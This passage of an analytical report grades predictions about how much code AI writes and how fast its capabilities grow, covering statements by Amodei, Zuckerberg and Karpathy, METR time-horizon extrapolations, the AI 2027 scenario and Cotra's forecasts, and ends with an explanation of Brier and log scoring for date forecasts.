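### The first verdicts

When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. These estimates are rough, but they would have to be far too low for the claim of 90% across the whole industry to be true.

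Amodei defended the prediction by applying it to Anthropic. In September he put Claude's share of the code there at "70, 80, 90%". That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, and Amodei answered "on many teams", but "not uniformly".

Ryan Greenblatt examined this claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, with a minority of teams near 90%. If every useful line counted, including single-use scripts, AI's share across the company was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

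Greenblatt concluded that Amodei's prediction was false even if it applied only to Anthropic, which he considered the charitable reading. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code 9 to 15 months after March 2025, not three to six. He was less worried by the miss than by Amodei's failure to admit it clearly.

Fortune (2026) judged the prediction more favorably in January, calling it largely true of Anthropic but not of most other businesses, where AI wrote 20% to 40% of the code. However, it reported the deadline as six to nine months, three months later than the one Amodei had set.

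### Four ways to count

Much of this disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose three programmers and an AI agent spend a week improving the booking site. The agent writes 9,000 lines, of which 5,000 are throwaway scripts, 1,600 fail review and 2,400 go into the site. The programmers write 1,000 lines and keep 800. Each side makes 20 commits (saved changes in the project's history). The agent finishes three of the week's ten planned tasks without anyone correcting its work.

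| Measure | Calculation | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines written | 9,000 of 10,000 | 90% |
| Lines kept | 2,400 of 3,200 | 75% |
| Commits | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Tasks finished without human correction | 3 of 10 | 30% |

Amodei could say that his prediction had come true on this team, but a critic could reply that AI did less than a third of the work. The share of lines written by AI is also easy to inflate. If the agent wrote another 10,000 throwaway lines, its share would rise to 95% without making the site any better.

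The last measure is the closest to end-to-end generation, but companies rarely publish it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports something similar for the company's own staff. On their most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and engineers chose which tasks to hand over, so this doesn't mean that Claude could do 76% of their work.

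### AI's share of code in 2026

The most dramatic reports come from individuals at the leading laboratories. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said he hadn't made even a small edit by hand for more than two months. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the share of code written by AI across the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%".

Anthropic's measurements put Claude's share of the lines of code the company merged at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic says its leaders' higher estimates, of 90% or more, include scripts and experimental code. It considers the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the other lines include code that other software generated automatically.

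Another of Anthropic's figures supports this. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. If a fifth of that code didn't come from Claude, engineers were producing up to 1.6 times their entire 2024 output without it. It would be strange for people who now mostly direct and review to type that much by hand, so much of that fifth was probably produced some other way. Claude's share of the code that somebody had to write may already have passed 90%.

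At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and engineers approved it. But EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The nearest substitutes are surveys. Technology professionals surveyed by the software company Sonar estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The surveys asked different questions, so the five-point gap isn't a reliable measure of growth. Few people also know exactly how much of their code AI wrote.

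GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, has records rather than estimates of pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before merging. Agents started over 40% of them in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. This share could overstate or understate how much code AI writes, since people may rewrite an agent's proposal, and AI may have written most of a proposal that a person started.

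Counting commits could give a very different answer. GitHub received about one billion commits in 2025, but by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. If people were committing no more often than in 2025, agents and other automatic tools would account for about 93% of the total. But nobody has published that breakdown, and some of the surge may come from new users, so this estimate is too weak to show that the prediction came true.

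### How late was the 90%?

Google's ratio of AI-written to human-written code went from 1:1 to 3:1 in about six months. A share of 90% is a ratio of 9:1, so at the same pace Google would have reached it six months later, in October 2026. On GitHub, the ratio of pull requests started by agents to all others also slightly more than tripled in six months. If that continues, agents will start 90% of pull requests around autumn 2027. Each estimate uses only two data points, so it could easily be off by many months.

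| Whose code, and how counted | Latest evidence | Delay after September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimates | None to a few months |
| Anthropic, merged lines | Over 80% in May 2026, probably an underestimate | Roughly 4 to 10 months |
| Google, new code | 75% in April 2026 | About a year, if growth continued |
| GitHub, pull requests | Over 40% in September 2026 | About two years, if growth continues |
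| The industry, by programmers' own estimates | 47% in 2026 | At least 15 months, and still open |

The claim about "essentially all" code did not come true for the industry by March 2026. At Anthropic, it was true of some engineers and perhaps nearly true of the company as a whole.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most software engineering, which sets a deadline of January 2027. This is a much bigger claim than his earlier one about code, because it includes design and other decisions that he had left to programmers in 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers were still choosing the goals and reviewing the results.

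### Zuckerberg's two dates

In January 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and other companies would have an AI that could act as "a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He expected it to be very expensive to run at first.

If this means writing code as well as such an engineer, his date was about half a year too early. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues', and by May 2026 they thought it was about as good. If it means doing the engineer's whole job, including working out what other people need, nobody has shown yet that AI can do it.

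Zuckerberg gave a second date in April 2025, when Patel asked him about automating AI research in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", and said he didn't mean autocomplete. "These efforts" were the projects to improve Llama, Meta's family of AI models, so the interview's title extended his guess to the whole company.

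Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused Zuckerberg of moving the goalposts. That seems unfair, since his two predictions can both be true. A company might have an AI engineer in 2025 and still write most of its code by hand because the AI costs too much.

The second deadline passed in October 2026, and Meta has published no figure for Llama research. People Matters, citing Business Insider, reports that Meta's internal targets for the first half of 2026 called for 65% of engineers in the division behind Facebook and WhatsApp to write more than 75% of their code with AI tools. If all engineers wrote equal amounts, meeting that target would guarantee an AI share of only about 49% (0.65 × 0.75), and "with AI tools" may include the autocomplete that Zuckerberg ruled out. His prediction about Llama probably came true, given the figures from Google and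 Anthropic, but Meta's own evidence doesn't establish it.

### Code, finished software and jobs

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, went much further than either of them. On 10 April 2025 he told a Washington conference that AI would replace "the vast majority of programmers" within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. He presented this as the industry's belief and jokingly called such views the "San Francisco Consensus".

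Replacing most programmers would require AI beyond level 5, since programmers also maintain old and unusual systems. Employers would also have to act on the new ability within the same year. AI had clearly not replaced most programmers by April 2026. Even at Anthropic, which was probably using AI more heavily than almost any other company, people still directed and checked the work.

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Amodei argues that a company whose code is 90% AI-written usually needs as many engineers, or more, because each gets more done. He estimated that some teams' productivity had risen about tenfold. Greenblatt guessed that the gain was less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. One reader objected that low-value code can't explain a low gain if the 90% refers to merged code, unless Anthropic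 had started merging much worse code.

Even if AI writes good code, engineers' output may rise only modestly. By Brooks's formula, if writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's week, removing all of that work multiplies output by about 1.7. The gain is larger if AI also speeds up testing and design. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers typically estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

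The best evidence from ordinary companies is Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), which studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output or employment. Review was the obstacle with agents, because reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

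If a team can review 10 changes a week and its agent writes 30, the other 20 have to wait. Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck and now has Claude read every proposed change first. The share of code written by AI can therefore rise while the amount of working software grows much less. Nor can we tell from that share whether anyone has deployed the software or will maintain it.

### Did the sceptics do better?

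Gary Marcus answered Amodei within days in *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man*, published in mid-March 2025. He described an experiment in which a Guardian reporter asked seven people to use AI to build a copy of Pac-Man, the 1980 arcade game, and the results were poor. Marcus asked how anyone would use AI to build a good copy of Zelda, a far larger game, the following year if it couldn't manage Pac-Man in 2025.

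Pac-Man is a small level 3 application. Seven attempts with the tools of early 2025 were fair evidence that people without programming skills couldn't rely on AI to build one then, but poor evidence about 2026. Agents that can build a small social network from a one-page description could very probably build Pac-Man now. Zelda is harder, and that case can't be scored because Marcus's question set no standard for a "high-quality" copy.

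His other claims have a mixed record. He called the idea that coders were on their way out "absurd", and he was right about the following year, unlike Schmidt. He also wrote that the tools of March 2025 couldn't replace an understanding of debugging. Within about a year, agents were debugging large programs by themselves for days, but this doesn't contradict his claim about the earlier tools. He later made a stronger claim, reported in Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, that language models would never deliver the promised digital workers, because companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". That claim has no deadline, so it could be disproved but never confirmed.

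Karpathy's view is more informative because he kept testing it on his own work. In October 2025 he had just finished nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small chatbot. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents had been "not net useful" for it. He had written his own method for synchronizing several processors, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He preferred autocomplete, and used agents mainly for routine code and for a programming language he knew less well.

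A few weeks later Karpathy had largely stopped programming by hand. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he went from about 80% manual coding in November to 80% agent coding in December. In February, Willison (2026) quoted his conclusion that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". His example was a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. By March he had stopped writing code entirely, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026).

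Karpathy's forecast of a decade was about agents that resemble an employee or intern whom a company might hire, as Willison (2025) noticed at the time. It wasn't about coding agents, so it shouldn't be counted as wrong by more than nine years. Karpathy thought such an agent would need to see, use a computer and remember what people told it, and that solving these problems would take about ten years. He offered no calculation, only a feeling based on some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

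His reversal shows that a judgement about current tools can quickly become outdated, but the longer forecast runs until about 2035. Afterwards he still complained that agents made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and didn't ask for clarification when confused, which would call for a lot of supervision in an intern.

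## How accurate were forecasts built on trends and scenarios?

Forecasts that extrapolated earlier trends to the end of 2025 were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. The scenario *AI 2027* described progress about one and a half times as fast as actual progress over its first nine months. In 2026, forecasts underestimated progress instead, and several forecasts of how long a software task AI could finish were out of date within weeks. Few of these forecasts mention a deployed application, so using them to predict when AI could build one requires a separate argument that a given benchmark score or task length implies that ability.

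### From a doubling time to a date

Karpathy based his estimate of ten years on a feeling, whereas a trend forecast relies on a calculation. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI's ability, fits a curve to its past growth and extends the curve to a threshold. The forecaster then argues that an AI system above the threshold could do the job.

For software, the usual measure is METR's time horizon. If the horizon is *h* today and doubles every *d* days, the number of days until it reaches a threshold *H* is

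d × log₂(H / h)

Suppose the music teacher's booking site would take a skilled developer 160 hours, or four working weeks. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed METR's measurements of the length of tasks it could complete, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. To reach 160 hours, the first figure would have to double about 6.1 times and the second about 8.6 times.

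Estimates of the doubling time also vary. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new results, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days.

| Doubling time | 160-hour tasks at 50% success | 160-hour tasks at 80% success |
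| --- | --- | --- |
| 210 days | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| 135 days | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 110 days | June 2027 | March 2028 |

The earliest and latest dates are three years apart, although they start from the same model. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 9 to 17 months. An error in the starting point would move the dates less. The systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, is 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months.

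Later models provide a rough test of the trend. If horizons had doubled every 135 days, the best in February 2026 would have been about 5.8 hours at a 50% success rate and 64 minutes at 80%. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, were about 14.5 hours at 50%, or 2.5 times the trend's prediction, and about one hour at 80%, almost exactly as predicted. The test is rough because, as METR (2026) acknowledged, the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

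Fitting a single growth rate also assumes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is as hard as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so a model's time horizon can rise from 2 minutes to 30 with little real improvement. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. GPT-5's time horizon at 50% success was already past that range, so the small difference in difficulty there can't explain the fast growth since then.

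The last step, inferring the capability from the threshold, has the least evidence. In March 2026 Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs such as writing a compiler, although she estimated about 12 hours for METR's ordinary tasks. AI could build the booking site well before the table's later dates if somebody writes an exact specification, but a 160-hour horizon may not be enough if the request is one vague sentence.

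### What 421 people expected of 2025

In its annual forecasting survey, AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the values of several measures of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, far earlier than most researchers did in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

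The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecast implied. A figure above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Actual | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing Python software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on an ordinary computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
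| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

SWE-bench Verified is closest to level 1, since most of its repairs are small. People predicted scores that were too high because scores often rise quickly past the middle of the scale and laboratories train their models to do well on this benchmark. Epoch AI found both arguments reasonable and could not explain why scores stopped near 81%. Faulty questions were probably not the reason, since the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

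OSWorld is more relevant to level 4. Its tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, need the same skill as working through settings pages in a browser, which took up most of Karpathy's time on MenuGen. So these forecasters expected too much progress on repairing code and too little on using a computer, which AI must do for much of deployment.

The forecasters' biggest miss was revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date and partly because they underestimated growth. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Even from the right starting point, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8 times.

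People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Accuracy over one year therefore does little to help us decide which group's long-range dates to believe.

### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a company that automates its own programming and goes on to build superintelligence during 2027. They gave numbers for many of the steps so that readers could check them. In February 2026 they compared the numbers for 2025 with what had happened and concluded, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), that progress on these measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

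That figure is a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the forecast speed. One way to calculate it is to compare how long the same change took in reality and in the forecast. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April 2025, when the scenario came out, to $500 billion in October. In the scenario, a company reached $500 billion in June. The change took six months instead of two, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

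Another way is to compare the gains by a fixed date. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. The gain was therefore 2.5 points instead of 13, a multiplier of 0.19. This result depends heavily on the starting score. A reader who replied to tdo put the best score at the scenario's publication at about 64%, presumably counting only publicly available models. From that starting score, the gain was 10.5 points instead of 21, a multiplier of 0.5.

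When many multipliers are combined into one, the result also depends on whether the average is taken over single predictions or over categories. The Project graded 15 predictions, of which seven were about computing power, where reality was mostly on pace. Suppose those seven each had a multiplier of 1, and the other eight each had 0.5 and fell into four categories of two. The average over single predictions would be (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15, or 0.73, while the average over the five categories would be (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5, or 0.60.

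The real figures also vary with the method of averaging. Grouping predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The Project preferred the lower range because it considers computing power less central to tracking AI progress. That seems right for a forecast about software, since a laboratory can buy more chips without its models getting better at programming. However, the 84% figure is also arithmetically correct.

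The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which version is graded, because the graph that the Project published with the scenario contained an error. At 80% success, METR's horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve from the same April 2025 model. In August 2025, another reader in tdo's thread saw that the published curve showed a four-hour horizon at the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and thought no model would close the gap by then. The reader was right, since the best horizon was still an hour and a half in April 2026.

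The corrected curve is better for judging the team's reasoning, and the published one is better for judging the forecast the public received. The team also can't be accused of choosing the published curve after seeing the results.

Being on pace in 2025 is also weak evidence of being on pace in 2026, because the corrected curve gets steeper. It reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, from April, at 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching 120 hours from there by the end of December would take 5.3 doublings, or one every seven weeks. It is unknown whether any model has done that, because capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues note in the title of their update.

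The Project also graded the scenario's written descriptions and found most of those for 2025 on pace, including the prediction that coding agents would take instructions and make substantial changes on their own. The Project had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real lead to be two months at most. Some descriptions were too vague to grade properly. For example, the scenario had companies updating their models "frequently", which one reader pointed out could mean every day or every few months.

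In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the overall multiplier to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from a change in the list of predictions. AI Futures Project had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power.

### The moving date for full coding automation

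The scenario reaches full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months (21/0.65), or until December 2027. The Project thought mid-2028 was more realistic because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

The Project defines full coding automation as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. This is closest to level 5, but it concerns the company's own software rather than the sites that small firms order. A company could also reach this point while its engineers were still useful, because it would only have to prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI.

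AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the milestone three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new model forecast that AI would speed up research less along the way. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was then late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

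Kokotajlo had changed two numbers. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the horizon that full automation would require, at 80% success, from three years to one. A simple calculation shows how much each matters. Starting from Opus 4.6's one hour and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, three years is 12.6 doublings away and one year is 11. At 5.5 months each, 12.6 doublings take 69 months; at 4 months each, 11 take 44. The faster doubling accounts for about 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower threshold for the other 6. (The Project's own dates are earlier than these because its model has growth speeding up.)

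New measurements supported the faster doubling time, but the lower threshold rested on how impressive Kokotajlo found Opus 4.6, which is much harder for others to check. By August the Project was calling this a huge weakness, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does.

It therefore added a method based on uplift, the ratio of engineers' speed with AI to their speed without it. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the forecast is May 2028. If the excess doubles every three and a half months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date becomes November 2027. If it doubles every five months but uplift was only 1.04,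 roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, the date is spring 2030.

A third method, based on revenue, gave a date similar to those from the other two. The Project found this encouraging, though it admitted that its members might have chosen their inputs with the answer in mind.

Less than three months later, in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led the Project to a much earlier forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.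 Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers, so the two dates shouldn't be treated as one series. But an AI that could replace a company's researchers could presumably replace its programmers too.

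The new forecast depends on a report that outsiders can't fully examine, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the August model was not far wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also asked why they had waited for METR when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months.

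### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's forecast of 14 January was a careful extrapolation that quickly failed. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

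Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours, came out in February. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

Most of the error in her forecast came from one jump. From 12 hours, AI needed only one more doubling to reach her median of 24, and even at the old pace of seven months per doubling it would have done so by September. Her new guess required faster progress, with a doubling about every three months. We can't tell from METR's tasks whether it came true.

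Cotra scored ten other forecasts in mid-August on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas, she had given about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do one task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance that it would be able to do a harder one.

| Area | 80% task | Status in August | 20% task | Status in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
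| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | A somewhat coherent four-minute film | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Making games | A decent visual novel | Probably met | An excellent visual novel or text adventure | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Met "in spirit" |

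The game-making task is a level 3 prediction. From a one-paragraph prompt, AI had to make a visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads a story and chooses what happens next. The game had to last at least two hours and be about as good as the worst visual novels that dozens of people buy on Steam, an online game shop. Several games on Steam are advertised as made almost entirely by AI. Cotra suspected that people had guided most of them with more than one paragraph, but thought a good set-up could probably meet her terms.

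A visual novel has no payments or private data, so it is much easier to get right than the booking site. The harder version required either ten hours of play as good as an admired text adventure's or a visual novel clearly better than a well-regarded one, and AI had produced neither.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. This is an overall impression, and the number of tasks met doesn't clearly support it. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). If the chance of success had been constant throughout the year, the expected number by mid-August would have been 3.7, and on a generous count there were four. But AI improves during a year, so more of the successes should come late, which makes four by mid-August somewhat early.

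AI progress was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts in mathematics but roughly on track in organising. Planning a wedding involves going back and forth with caterers and photographers, and Cotra thought that agents' poor reliability and judgement would hurt them badly there. Deploying the booking site also involves dealing with other companies, for payments and hosting, so organising may be the better guide to level 4. Cotra noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

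### Eight-hour tasks by 2030

The LEAP panel's predictions for the end of 2026, made in a survey that April and May, proved too low. In the same survey, the panel made a longer-term forecast of when AI would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

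The best horizon at 80% was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so eight hours was 2.4 doublings away. If reaching it took until 2030, each doubling would take 18 to 23 months, about three times as long as the slowest recent estimate. The experts' forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown.

After METR's measurement of Mythos Preview, 1.4 doublings remained. Counting from that model's release in April, a doubling time of 135 days gives October 2026, and 210 days gives January 2027. For the experts' date to be right, each doubling would now have to take about three years.

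Anthropic has released stronger models since then, so AI has probably reached eight hours already or will do so within months. That would make the experts' median about three to four years too late and the superforecasters' one to two. But METR has published no 80% horizon that would confirm this or rule it out. GPT-5's 50% horizon was more than five times its 80% horizon. If the ratio is similar for current models, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of over 40 hours, and METR considers its older tasks unreliable beyond 16 hours.

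## How is a forecast of a date scored?

People usually judge a forecast of a date by counting the years between the forecast's median date and the event. That count ignores how sure the forecaster was, and it can't be calculated until the event happens. Proper scoring rules turn the whole probability distribution into one number, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Some of these rules also work before the event happens, provided that nobody chooses the scoring day based on how close the event seems.

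### What a count of years leaves out

Suppose that in January 2023 two forecasters, A and B, predicted when an AI system would take an application from a plain-language request to real users (level 4). A's median was 3 years away, in January 2026, and B's was 12 years away, in January 2035. Both gave exponential distributions, which means that the chance of the event in the coming month stays the same for as long as the event hasn't happened. If the median is *m* years, the probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

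F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Judges who accept the App Store trial as level 4 would date the event to April 2026, 3.25 years after the forecasts. That would make A three months too early and B almost nine years too late.

A third forecaster, C, had the same median as A but was 99.7% sure that the event would come within three months of it (C's distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one month). Counting how many years each median was off gives A and C the same score, even though April 2026 was at the edge of what C thought possible, while A had left a 47% chance that the event would come later than that.

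Other judges might rule that a breathing-exercise app with no accounts or payments doesn't count, and that level 4 had not arrived by December 2026. The event would then be censored, meaning that we know only that its date is later than that. A's median would be at least 11 months too early, but nobody could say yet whether B's was too early or too late.

### The Brier score

A distribution contains a yes-or-no forecast for every date. A's gives a 50% chance that the event has happened by the end of 2025 and 60% by the end of 2026. B's gives 16% and 21%. The Brier score of each such forecast is

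(p − y)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event has happened by that date and 0 if it hasn't. Lower is better. Glenn Brier proposed it in a weather journal in 1950 and, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play.

Suppose the event happens in 2026. The table also gives the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. A higher log score is better.

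| Checkpoint | A's probability | A's Brier score | A's log score | B's probability | B's Brier score | B's log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2025: not yet | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 16% | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| End of 2026: happened | 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | 21% | 0.63 | −1.58 |
| Total | | 0.41 | −1.20 | | 0.66 | −1.75 |

B is well ahead at the first checkpoint and far behind at the second. Over the two together, A wins on both scores.

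The proof that the Brier score is proper takes only a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is *q* but states *p*. By the forecaster's own lights, the penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability *q* and p² with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so stating any probability other than the one the forecaster believes increases the expected penalty.

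Some formulas that look just as sensible fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster who is asked whether a fair die will land on six says 17% and scores 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% averages a better score, 0.80. Under the same formula, A would have expected a higher score from giving 100% instead of 60% for the end of 2026.

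### The log score

The log score is proper too. A forecaster who believes *q* and states *p* expects to score q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to *p* is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when it is above, so the expected score is highest at *p* = *q*.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log score has no lower limit. If B had given only a 1% chance for the end of 2026, B's Brier score for that date would have been 0.98 and the log score −4.6. At 0.01%, the Brier score would hardly have changed, but the log score would have been −9.2. Metaculus chose log scores because one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with large consequences, for which the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot.

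Scoring the exact date takes one more step. A's probability that the event would fall within 2026 was 60.3% − 50.0%, or 10.3%, and B's was 4.7%. The logarithms are −2.27 and −3.05. One could use months or days instead of years, but the probabilities would shrink towards zero for everybody. The log score of a date therefore uses the probability density, which is the probability per year at that moment. For an exponential distribution it is

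f(t) = (ln 2 / m) × 2^(−t/m)

At 3.25 years, A's density is 0.109 per year and B's is 0.048, so their log scores are −2.22 and −3.04. C's log score is −2.93. C was as good as A when measured by how many years the median missed by, but its log score is almost as bad as that of B, whose median was off by nearly nine years.

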